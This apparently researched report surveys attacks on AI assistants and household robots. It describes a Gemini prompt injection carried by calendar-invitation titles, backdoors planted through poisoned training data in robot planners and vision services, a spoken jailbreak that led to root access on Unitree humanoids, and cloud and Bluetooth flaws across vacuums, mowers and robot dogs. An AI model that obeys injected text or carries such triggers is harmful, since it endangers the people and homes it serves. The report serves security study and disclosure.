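Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can read a user's calendar and operate smart-home devices. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack that used the calendar to take control of the devices. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. The instruction had no effect until the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, which brought the title into the model's context. After the victim's next routine reply, Gemini opened the windows, started the boiler or switched on the lights.

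Google had built a safeguard against this. Gemini consists of a central model and several specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for the home, and only the central model may start an agent. But the calendar agent has to report events to the central model, and its report included the stranger's text.

The home devices account for three of the paper's 14 scenarios. In others, Gemini deleted appointments, revealed the user's location or joined a video call that showed the user to the attacker. Nassi and colleagues ran all the scenarios on their own accounts and recorded them on video. They don't report how often attempts failed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, points out that the instruction takes effect only when the assistant retrieves the invitation, which is not guaranteed.

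The attacker needed the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar had to accept the invitation. Google Calendar lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. The stricter settings are better at blocking strangers than colleagues or former partners, who may count as known senders.

Nassi and colleagues rate the overall risk from the opened windows as "critical" because of privacy, since someone could photograph the resident through them. On their scale for physical safety, the windows score one level lower, "severe", because a burglar might climb in. The boiler and the lights are "moderate". The researchers reserve the top safety level for threats to life, such as a stranger taking over a moving car.

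The team reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop a fix. In a statement printed in the paper, Google says it now asks users to confirm sensitive actions, including control of devices, and has improved its filtering of suspicious links and hidden instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests and was satisfied with the results, but published no success rates. Google calls the scenarios "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had filmed them.

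Nassi and colleagues estimate that good defences would lower the risk from the windows to "medium" and from the boiler to "low". They based this on judgement rather than tests, assuming that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of powerful processors and several months. The defences they considered only partly overlap with those Google describes.

The study did not test a robot. The authors hope that companies will solve the problem before language models spread further into cars and humanoid robots. Their concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can open a window through a list of home devices could also operate a robot if someone added it to the list.

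### Backdoors in the training data

A backdoor is a change an attacker makes to the model itself, whereas a prompt injection targets a model that works as its maker intended. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means slipping in examples that pair a trigger with harmful behaviour. The model learns to do its normal job well and to misbehave when the trigger appears. A model with a well-made backdoor therefore passes ordinary tests, which don't contain the trigger.

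A robot maker may rent a general language model and add a small set of numbers, tuned for one kind of work, that steers its answers. In *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) hid their backdoor in this addition. The general model itself contained no backdoor, so inspecting it would not have revealed one.

The training set contained 5,000 examples of household tasks. In most tests, the team used two triggers and poisoned 10% of the data for each. In tests with ten or twenty triggers, 1% was enough. Across seven open language models, the triggers produced the harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time.

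These rates count each harmful step separately, so a plan that had the robot find and pick up a knife but do nothing with it would score two-thirds. This partial credit makes little difference here, because even a rate of 97.3% means that at least 92% of the three-step plans included the final, dangerous step.

Without a trigger, the tampered models almost never produced a harmful step. In a simulated home, they completed between 45% and 71% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, compared with 37% to 69% for clean ones. A maker who tested the planner on everyday chores would have had no reason to suspect tampering. Testing with random unfamiliar words might have worked a little better, because in a version with ten triggers, such words accidentally set off the harmful plan in up to 2.5% of cases.

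The team also ran the planner on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand on the table. When someone asked it to serve an apple and included the trigger word, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and used it on the hand. The arm was the only physical robot tested, and Al Nahian and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran on it. The near-perfect success that Koetsier (2026) reports "across various robot models" in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* was across seven language models, and no humanoid was involved.

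After poisoning the training data, the attacker still has to get the trigger word into a request. The robot's software must also accept a command to cut a hand, and a maker could block that command in the skill interface.

A trigger can also be something the owner would say anyway. In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (April 2026), Xie and Wei-Kocsis studied a small robot car whose language model had been customised with an add-on file of a kind that developers share freely online. They trained the add-on with about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, a far larger poisoned share than in MuTRAP. The trigger was a plain phrase that fits naturally into a request, and it was meant to make the car turn left whatever the user had asked for. The attack worked in 83% of attempts on average across four models, while requests without the phrase still led to the correct action more than 93% of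 the time.

The researchers' most useful result is that the attack failed when they poisoned only the stage at which the model describes its next move in ordinary language. The description was wrong, but when the software then prompted the model for the actual command, the model followed the user's request and the car drove correctly. The backdoor worked only when the poisoned examples contained commands in the exact format the control software requires. The software let these false commands through because it checks whether a command is well formed, but not whether anyone requested it.

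*Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes TrojanRobot, an attack through a tampered vision service that the robot's builder gets from another company. When an everyday object chosen as the trigger appears in the camera's view, the service swaps the objects in a task, stalls the robot or directs it to an object of the attacker's choice. The three stronger versions succeeded 86% to 90% of the time in simulators but only 35% to 56% on a real arm. The arm was already unreliable, completing just 59% of its normal tasks without tampering. As with jailbreaks, a more capable robot carried out the attack better. With the best vision model, the version that picks a new target worked 83% of the time.

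Attackers can also plant backdoors in VLAs. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes hidden text triggers that make such a model fail in a way the attacker chose.

### How close the attacker has to be

These attacks differ most in what has to be inside the home when the robot misbehaves.

| Attack | What must be present in the home | What the attacker does elsewhere | Remote hijacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed signs, notes and leaflets (Burbano and colleagues, Samarakoon and colleagues, VicOne) | The text, in the camera's view | Prepares the text | No, as tested |
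| Calendar invitation (Nassi and colleagues) | Nothing from the attacker | Sends the invitation over the internet | Yes, but of home devices |
| Backdoor with an unusual trigger word (Al Nahian and colleagues) | Someone who puts the word into a request | Tampers with training | No, as tested |
| Backdoor with an everyday phrase (Xie and Wei-Kocsis) | An owner who happens to say it | Distributes a tampered add-on | Remote sabotage, without live control |
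| Tampered vision service (Wang, Pan and colleagues) | The trigger object | Supplies the service | Remote sabotage, without live control |

The first row includes a borderline case. VicOne's chief executive suggests that a household robot might one day read a harmful instruction in a newspaper advertisement. The attack would be literally remote, since the advertiser would be outside the home. But it would be closer to leaving a trap than to taking control, because the advertiser would not know whether a robot ever looked at the page or who was standing nearby when it did.

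Someone who plants a backdoor through the supply chain controls only one behaviour, which they have to choose months in advance. If the trigger is an everyday phrase or object, they can't choose the moment or the victim, and they can't see the room. They may reach many people, though, because a maker that builds a tampered component into its product would deliver it to every customer. A backdoor is therefore a poor way to hurt a particular person and a more plausible way to harm a company or a large number of its customers. None of these studies reports finding such a backdoor in a robot on sale.

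Only the calendar invitation meets the full definition of a remote attack, and it targeted an assistant on a phone. A household robot would be open to the same kind of attack if its maker let the model both read messages from outsiders and move the robot without a person's approval.

### Defences and their price

Researchers have tested several defences against printed text and planted triggers, with very uneven results. The three figures in each of the first three rows are for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B.

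| Defence | Attack | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore written instructions in the scene | Printed notes (Samarakoon and colleagues) | 27.0%, 29.4%, 5.0% | 6.7%, 0.3%, 0% |
| Asking the same model to check its plan | Printed notes | 27.0%, 29.4%, 5.0% | 4.1%, 2.9%, 0% |
| Covering all text in the image | Printed notes | 27.0%, 29.4%, 5.0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
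| Asking a second model whether the command fits the request | Backdoor in a robot car (Xie and Wei-Kocsis) | 83% | About 20% |
| Removing parts of the model, or training it further | Tampered vision service, basic version (Wang, Pan and colleagues) | 31% | 26% and 27% |

Covering the text is the only defence in the table that succeeded completely, but it is also the least practical, because the robot can no longer read a medicine bottle, a food packet or a warning sign. None of the three defences against notes reduced performance on the sorting task, but sorting plastic fruit requires no reading. A maker could perhaps cover text by default and uncover it only when the owner's request requires reading, although the robot would then also see a note placed beside the medicine.

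A model asked to check its own plan can still be misled, because the check uses the same picture with the same note in it. Most of the remaining failures involved notes written to look like safety or operator messages. Li, Kang and colleagues tested an attack that uses text on walls and furniture, and existing safeguards also did poorly against it. The attack still succeeded 52% of the time with one safeguard in place and 65% with another.

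The second model in the robot-car study receives only the request and the proposed command, so misleading text in the room can't influence it, but it also has no way to detect a child in the robot's path. Adding it increased the time from request to movement from under one second to eight or nine. An owner might accept that delay before the robot starts on the dishes, but not when telling it to stop.

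Blurring, compressing or otherwise distorting the camera image had almost no effect on the attack through the tampered vision service. Removing parts of the model and training it further helped slightly against the basic version. The stronger versions run on another company's servers, where the robot's builder cannot inspect or change the model. Al Nahian and colleagues discuss several defences against MuTRAP but leave testing them to future work.

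Google's main remedy, asking the user to confirm, doesn't depend on the model recognising a hidden instruction, because a person has to approve the action. It suits a window, which opens once, better than a robot arm, which makes hundreds of small movements to clear a table. People who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve. One of Nassi and colleagues' proposals would reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for actions the assistant takes after reading outside material. A robot could apply the same rule to whole tasks. It would carry out a spoken request at once, but would ask first if it had just read an email or a web page.

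A weakness of all these measurements is that the researchers designed the notes and triggers before adding the defences, so the attacks were not adapted to get past them. Samarakoon and colleagues say their defences still need testing against notes optimised by computer. Such optimisation nearly tripled the success of the signs in the drone-landing test.

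## Takeovers of humanoids and robot dogs through ordinary software flaws

Jailbreaks and hidden notes work only if the language model complies, but an intruder with root access doesn't need the model. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a master program on the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, supervises 26 others. The chat service is one of these and runs separately from movement, so an intruder can ignore it.

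*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who took over a G1 in 2026, on other uses of root access. He says an intruder could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones, replace its AI models, tamper with its movement software or switch off collision detection. These are his views of what is possible, not test results. Better refusal training would have prevented at most one of the takeovers below, the one that began with a spoken sentence.

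### Four recurring mistakes

Most of these takeovers relied on a few mistakes that programmers have known about for decades. One is to put the same secret key in every robot. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to guess. But if all robots share one key, anyone who extracts it from a single robot can use it on the rest. The remaining uncertainty is log₂(1) = 0 bits, the figure that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give for Unitree's shared keys.

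Setup is another weak point. A new robot needs the home's Wi-Fi password before it can go online, so the owner's phone usually sends the password over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The robot has no record of its owner yet, so a careful maker might require someone to press a button on it first. Unitree's robots accepted setup messages from people nearby without such a check.

A missing ownership check is a flaw in the maker's servers. The server confirms that a user has a valid account but not that the user owns the robot, so anyone with an account can access other people's robots.

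The last mistake is failing to check input, which lets the robot run outside text, such as a Wi-Fi name, as a command on its own computer. This resembles prompt injection, but programmers have reliable ways to keep data and commands separate in ordinary software.

Commercial pressure helps explain why such old mistakes appear in new robots, according to the robotics engineer Lin Yipei in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025). About 80% of Unitree's robot dogs went to research, education and consumers in 2024, and makers often ship such machines with remote login and low-level control switched on for developers. Makers of mass-produced goods such as cars usually switch these functions off.

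### Unitree's robots from 2025 to 2026

Unitree accounts for most of the publicly reported flaws partly because researchers can afford its robots, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security firm Alias Robotics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Unitree's long list of known flaws therefore doesn't prove that its rivals' robots are safer.

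| Disclosure | Robots | Distance | Control gained | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 backdoor, March 2025 | Go1 robot dog, all three versions | Anywhere, over the internet | Full control, cameras and a way into the owner's network | Remote access, on video and at a meeting |
| Alias Robotics' assessment, September 2025 | G1 | Bluetooth range | Root access | The robot's hardware, files and network traffic |
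| UniPwn, September 2025 | Go2 and B2 robot dogs, G1 and H1 humanoids | Bluetooth range | Root access | Forcing a robot to restart |
| Laflamme's local route, August 2026 | G1 EDU, the education and research model | A cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi | Root access | Takeover of a G1 |
| Laflamme's Bluetooth route, August 2026 | G1 EDU | Bluetooth range, with help from Unitree's cloud | Root access | Takeover, and spread between two robots in one room |

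The Go1's backdoor was a hidden way into the device, unlike the planted behaviours in language models. An undocumented program that started with the robot connected it to a commercial remote-access service. Anyone with a valid key to the service could control the dog from anywhere, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure from a hackers' group that registers security flaws. CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* reports that all three versions, priced from $2,500 to $8,500, contained the program.

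AHA! tentatively rated the flaw 6.1 out of 10, a middling score that reflects the need for a key. However, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who came across a public web interface could, without a key, see where the dogs were and watch live video from those online. That access makes the score seem low for people who keep the dog at home.

In December 2023, Unitree received a first warning on Twitter about a suspected backdoor. The researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed the company the next day. Unitree cancelled the key on 23 March without announcing it. This shut out strangers, but the program stayed on the dogs. AHA! warns that a new key would reopen the connection and advises owners to remove the program.

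### What Alias Robotics found in the G1

Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart, examined its files and monitored its network traffic for the firm's full assessment, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. He found that fixed keys protected the robot's settings and that it kept lasting connections to outside servers. During a ten-minute recording, it sent reports every five minutes on its battery, joints and running programs.

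The assessment's summary also lists sound and pictures among the data sent. The evidence for this is weaker. In the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their inspection could not confirm that the robot used its audio, video and mapping channels for surveillance. The reports they recorded were about 4.6 kilobytes each. They also measured traffic of about one megabit per second on the same connection, thousands of times what those reports would need, and don't explain the difference. CIIRC, a Czech research institute, cautions in *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots* that direct public evidence on the G1 comes mainly from these two studies and that nobody has replicated it at scale across firmware versions. (Firmware is a device's built-in software.)

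The assessment adds little evidence of a takeover beyond UniPwn. It covers the same Bluetooth flaw, and Makris and Finisterre, who discovered that flaw, co-wrote the shorter paper. In the new experiment, the team ran an AI hacking program on the G1 and directed it at Unitree's servers. The program mapped possible ways in, but the servers rejected anonymous logins and the team chose not to try the robot's own credentials. It therefore remains unproven that an intruder could use one hacked G1 to control the others through the cloud. Alias Robotics makes the hacking program and recommends software of that kind as a defence, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

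The team told Unitree about the flaws before publishing. They call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. If they are right, competing robots may be even less secure. One comparison in the shorter paper lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, although the same paper reports several.

### UniPwn and the promised fixes

Makris and Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on Unitree robots, on 20 September 2025. It exploited shared keys, a setup channel open to anyone nearby and unchecked input. One flaw affected robots as different as a small robot dog and a full-size humanoid because Unitree bases the firmware of all its models on the same code, according to the US National Vulnerability Database.

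The published demonstration only made a robot restart, but Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also install hidden software that steals data and blocks later updates. This is plausible, since root access covers the update system too.

The two researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to owners "in the near future". Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network with Bluetooth turned off until then, and said they would have to hack their own robot to secure it properly.

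It is unclear how many robots received the fixes. Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, reports that the video maker Benn Jordan still found an easily exploited flaw in a Unitree dog's Wi-Fi password field, as well as the Go1 backdoor. Posch gives neither the model nor the firmware version, so the dog may have been an old one that nobody had updated, but owners have such dogs too.

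New flaws also kept appearing. In February 2026, *CVE-2026-1442*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described a built-in key that would let an outsider alter Unitree's firmware updates. The flaw appeared to affect every product the company then sold, but no one had publicly documented a way to get an altered update onto a robot. The same month, NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* described a Go2 flaw that gave root access to someone on the same network, and the intruder's change survived a restart.

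The latest Go2 entry, from 24 October 2026, is for a flaw rated 9.4 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), an attacker could exploit it over a network without a login, although the owner would have to do something ordinary at the right moment. The rating allows for attacks from across the internet, but OffSeq lists no known exploitation. The fixed-version field on its page is blank, while AI-generated advice on the same page recommends a version with an "official fix", so an owner could not tell whether a fix exists.

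### Laflamme's takeover of the G1

Laflamme's disclosure of 27 August 2026 describes two routes to root access on the G1 EDU. The local route goes through the chat service, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). The service accepted files without proper checks, and other weaknesses let an attacker run them, so the attack didn't depend on persuading a language model. Adding a chat feature can therefore make a robot less secure even if the model behind it works as intended.

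The Bluetooth route worked because Unitree's cloud did not check ownership before giving out a robot's secret key. Anyone with a free account could get the key for a nearby G1, then take over the robot because its firmware did not check input properly. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, points out that both routes require the attacker to be close, although some headlines called the attack remote. A neighbour might manage it through a wall, but a stranger in another country would need a device within Bluetooth range.

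Accounts differ on which robots are vulnerable. Laflamme's title refers to any G1 in Bluetooth range, whereas INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists only the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree sells the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in its other robots, so INCIBE's narrower claim is safer to rely on.

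Unitree handled this report much better than the earlier ones. It added the ownership check to its cloud in July, about two months after hearing of the problem, and paid Laflamme $5,000 for reporting the two routes. He called the collaboration close to ideal. However, the check doesn't repair the firmware, and the Bluetooth route still worked afterward for someone who already had a robot's key or whose account was linked to that robot. This could include a former partner who once set the robot up.

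Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme had not tested it. The main flaw is therefore fixed on the server and probably on robots whose owners have installed the update.

### Spread from one robot to the next

Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn wormable because an infected robot could find and take over others in Bluetooth range. Their published demonstration did not include this, but Laflamme tested it with two G1s in the same room. His result shows that one robot can infect another, but provides little evidence about a chain of infections.

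Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on two numbers:

R = n × p

Here n is the average number of vulnerable robots that an infected one meets, and p is the chance of taking over each of them. The worm dies out if R is below 1. In Laflamme's test, n was 1, so R could not exceed 1 even if every attack succeeded. In a warehouse where each robot passes ten others, R would exceed 1 if more than a tenth of the attacks succeeded.

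Hardly any homes have a humanoid, so n is close to zero in most streets. A Bluetooth worm is a problem today for laboratories, factories and robot shops. It would be a problem for blocks of flats only if these machines sold as widely as vacuums.

The two flaws also differ in how easily Unitree could stop an outbreak. A G1 infected using Laflamme's method had to get the next robot's key from Unitree's cloud, so the company could stop the spread by changing its server. UniPwn used a key already present in every robot, so stopping it requires updating each robot, and an intruder with root access may have blocked the updates.

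### The punch at GEEKCon

The best-known takeover of a humanoid took place in late 2025 at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai. Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security research firm DARKNAVY took control of a robot with a spoken command and used it to infect another, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). The attack reached the second robot, which was offline, by short-range radio, as OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports. The researchers then gave a hostile command, and a robot walked up to a mannequin and struck it, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*.

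Qu writes in the abstract of *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk for the Chaos Computer Club's congress, that one spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the language model on a Unitree humanoid and that the team then used this to gain root access. With root access, they could make the robot move regardless of how the model would have responded, though much of the coverage gives the impression that someone talked a robot into throwing a punch.

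A demonstration for the news service Yicai supports this reading. Qiao reports that about a minute into Qu's attack, the light on a Unitree humanoid's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xiao Xuangan said that the attacker first takes control and then bypasses the official remote control to drive the motors directly.

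The accounts of the mannequin don't make clear whether that hostile command went through the language model or straight to the motors, and they give no success rate. The abstract doesn't name the model or explain how its answer led to root access. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a language model can be a way into a robot's computer, but little evidence about whether a model would follow a command to hit someone. Training the model to refuse would help less here than preventing it from running code on the robot.

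According to Qu's abstract, the team could take complete control of any internet-connected Unitree robot, including its camera and loudspeaker, by also exploiting a flaw in Unitree's cloud service. This is the team's most important claim for households, though it received less attention than the punch. If it is true, an attacker would not need to be within earshot or Bluetooth range. The Go1 backdoor is the only other case here in which researchers reported full control from anywhere, and it required a valid key. The abstract gives no details of tests on other people's robots and doesn't mention a fix, so the claim is serious but harder to assess than UniPwn.

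The team also unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled in the cheaper G1 AIR. An intruder can therefore restore abilities that a maker has only switched off in software. DARKNAVY took an hour to gain control of a robot dog from another maker, Deep Robotics. Unlike Unitree, Deep Robotics had no security department when Qiao wrote in December 2025.

### The Vision 60's emergency stop

The Vision 60, made by the American company Ghost Robotics, is a large robot dog for armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory of 27 July, describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. One of them let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, control its movements and operate its emergency stop without logging in.

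A stranger who stops a robot in the middle of a staircase could endanger anyone below. A robot that its operator cannot stop is worse. Another of the flaws lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. The operator would presumably also lose the app's stop command. A stop switch wired directly to the motors' power supply would still work.

The third flaw lets someone with a modified app join a session and watch the video without the operator noticing. All three attacks require access to the robot's own network or the local one, so none would work from another country as described. ICS-CSIRT's earlier entry, *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), notes that the Vision 60 also accepts remote connections over the mobile phone network. That entry covers a separate login flaw, for which Ghost Robotics had released no fix when OffSeq's *CVE-2025-41108*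 described it.

INCIBE lists no solution for the three newer flaws, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still found none on 4 December 2026, more than four months after the advisory.

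## Cloud flaws that open a whole fleet of home robots

Most of the Unitree takeovers required the attacker to be within Bluetooth range or on the robot's own network. An attacker in another country can take over a robot more easily if the maker's servers pass on commands to other people's robots. Such flaws have exposed thousands of vacuums, mowers and talking toys at once. They are the best evidence for the second premise, that an outsider can reach a robot in someone's home.

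### Identity and permission

A home router normally blocks connections that start outside the home, so the robot opens a connection to its maker's server and keeps it open. The owner's phone sends commands to the server, which forwards them to the robot. An intruder who can get the server to forward a command doesn't need to be nearby or to break into the home's Wi-Fi.

Before forwarding anything, the server should verify who is asking (authentication), for example from a password or a digital certificate stored in a device. It should also check whether that person or device may control this particular robot (authorisation). Without the second check, anyone who can log in could control every robot connected to the server.

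For a user u and a robot r, the rule should be:

access(u, r) = identity(u) × permission(u, r)

Each term is 1 if its check succeeds and 0 if it fails. Since permission(u, r) is 1 only for robots that u owns or shares, one login normally gives access to one or two robots. If the server leaves out that term, the same login gives access to every robot the server can reach. An attacker can get a valid login by buying a robot, so they don't need to steal someone else's login.

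The mistake is easy to miss because a server without the permission check works normally when owners control only their own robots. Testers find the fault only if they try to control someone else's robot. Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester quoted by Rogerson (2026) in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, therefore recommends testing that each device has a unique identity and that this identity gives access only to the device's own data and functions.

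Bondu, a talking toy for children, is a simple example. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) describes how he and a fellow researcher logged in to the company's administration page with their own Google accounts. The page confirmed their identities through Google but didn't check whether they were authorized to use it. They could read every child's conversations with the toy, along with names, birth dates and the toy's approximate location. The flaw exposed more than 50,000 chat logs before the company fixed it, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026).

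The table compares five cases involving home robots. In most of them, far more robots were exposed than anyone took over.

| Robots | Number exposed | Control gained | What happened or what researchers tested | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Unknown | At least the loudspeaker | Intruders shouted abuse at owners | A later app version is free of one published flaw |
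| DJI Romo vacuums, February 2026 | About 6,700, in 24 countries | Cameras, microphones and floor plans | DJI's servers accepted one owner's login for the other vacuums | Fixed within weeks |
| Yarbo mowers, May 2026 | About 11,000 | Root access, movement, cameras and location | A researcher in Germany drove one mower onto a reporter in the US | Defended the access at first, then promised fixes |
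| Shark vacuums, July 2026 | About 674,000 replied in one region | Root access, and cameras on some models | A researcher controlled one of his own vacuums with another's certificate | Fixed on the servers on 20 July |
| Eiliko companions, October 2026 | About 68,000 | Conversations, memory and speech | A researcher changed what one reporter's robot said | Would not answer questions |

Such flaws are common among those that researchers have published. On 2 December 2026, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of its 255 robot-specific entries, or 65.5%, describe attacks that work over a network without a login or any action by the user. This is a share of recorded flaws and doesn't measure how many household robots are open to strangers.

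### Ecovacs and DJI

In 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs vacuums in people's homes and shouted abuse at the owners. This is the only one of the five cases in which strangers used the robots to harass the people who lived with them. Researchers found and reported the other four.

The flaws that experts later published in Ecovacs products don't explain how those intruders got in. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory, *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025). One flaw was a secret key shared between robots. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* (2025), an entry in a public register, rates it 6.3 out of 10 and says the attacker must be within Bluetooth range. Another was that the phone app did not properly check that it was connected to the real server. According to GCVE's *ECOVACS HOME mobile app plugins do not properly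 validate TLS certificates* (2025), an attacker could use this to steal login tokens, which an app sends to a server in place of a password. The entry lists version 3.0.0 of the app as unaffected.

A stolen token might work from anywhere, but the attacker would first have to intercept the owner's traffic, which exposes one household at a time. If the 2024 intruders used stolen logins, Ecovacs' permission checks could have worked as intended, because the server would have treated each intruder as the owner.

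A short-range flaw can still give a distant attacker control if someone near the robot carries out the first step. prog.world's *Hacking a robot vacuum cleaner and spying on its owner live* republishes a reporter's account of a test on one owner's vacuum. The reporter connected to the robot from a park outside the window, while a researcher in Germany spent an hour helping break into it. After several failures, they could see through its camera and make it tell the owner, by name, that it was watching him. An attack that needs an accomplice outside each house is unlikely to spread to a fleet, but it would suit someone who wanted to frighten one particular person.

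At DJI, the servers were at fault. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. Lichtenberg doesn't list driving other people's vacuums among the things he could do.

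Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* puts the number at about 6,700. It adds that DJI fixed the flaw within weeks and later paid Azdoufal $30,000. He had told the technology site The Verge about the flaw instead of exploiting it.

### Shark: vacuums seen and vacuums controlled

Shark's vacuums connect to their maker, SharkNinja, through Amazon's cloud, and each proves its identity with its own certificate. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that SharkNinja had not limited what each certificate could access. Someone who extracted the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud, and the vacuums ran those commands with root access. Tom's Hardware reports that this exposed live camera feeds, stored maps of homes and unencrypted Wi-Fi passwords.

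The attack combined three weaknesses. The vacuum did not protect its certificate well enough, the cloud gave that certificate too much power, and the robots ran commands from the cloud. Shuttleworth points out that each weakness might have looked minor to anyone testing only the robot or only the servers. Fixing any one of them would probably have stopped this attack.

Tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 vacuum serial numbers. Of those vacuums, 673,816 (44%) replied to a probe of the command function. He tested the takeover only on vacuums he had bought. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he had two and used one to control the other.

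The 1.5 million figure therefore counts vacuums seen on a network. It shows that one customer's certificate gave access to messages about other people's machines, which is already a privacy failure, but not that he could have moved those machines. The 674,000 that replied are a better guide to how many he might have controlled. The true number could be lower, because a reply doesn't prove that a takeover would have worked on that model. It could also be higher, because some vacuums may have been switched off that day and the count leaves out every other region.

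Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw, but few owners would notice a stranger silently watching through the camera.

Tokay0 says he reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March 2026, and that the company acknowledged it on 12 March and then missed its own completion date of 10 July. He also says the company played down the flaw's severity and questioned whether it needed an entry in the public register. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* reports that he published his method on 13 July, before the flaw was fixed. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July and says it has "completely addressed" the problem.

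Publishing the method before the flaw was fixed put owners at risk for a week, since anyone with a Shark vacuum could have tried it. But the company had already had more than four months to make the repair, which was a change to its own cloud settings and required nothing from owners. The repair came 141 days after the private report and seven days after publication, so publicity probably prompted it.

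### Yarbo's shared password

A permission check doesn't help if every robot has the same password, because the server can't tell them apart. Yarbo, owned by the Shenzhen company Hanyangtech, makes outdoor robots that mow lawns, clear snow or pull a trailer, depending on the attachment. Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers behind UniPwn, found that they all had the same administrator password and a remote-access connection that was always open. Clubic's *Tondeuse robot piratée* (2026) reports that several thousand machines could be reached from anywhere on the internet.

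The messaging system had so little protection that access to one robot amounted to access to the worldwide fleet, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). Gadget Review's *Why 11,000 Yarbo Robot Lawn Mowers Are A Security Nightmare* puts the fleet at about 11,000 robots, priced at around $5,000 each. Makris could also obtain owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and the robots' GPS coordinates. The coordinates make the flaw more dangerous because an intruder looking for a particular household could match a robot to an address.

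Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, describes lying down in front of a Yarbo mower. Makris, nearly 6,000 miles away in Germany, drove the 200-pound (91 kg) machine until it was climbing up Hollister's chest. Malwarebytes reports instead that Makris was run over by his own mower, and according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), the machine "nearly" ran over the reporter. Hollister's account is more credible because he was the person on the ground, and the security firm Kaspersky also describes him as the one the mower ran over.

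The test shows that someone on another continent can steer a heavy household machine into contact with a person. It is weaker evidence that this would work on an unwilling person, because Hollister knew the mower was coming and stayed where he was. Whether a stranger could steer the mower is also a separate question from how much harm its blades could have done.

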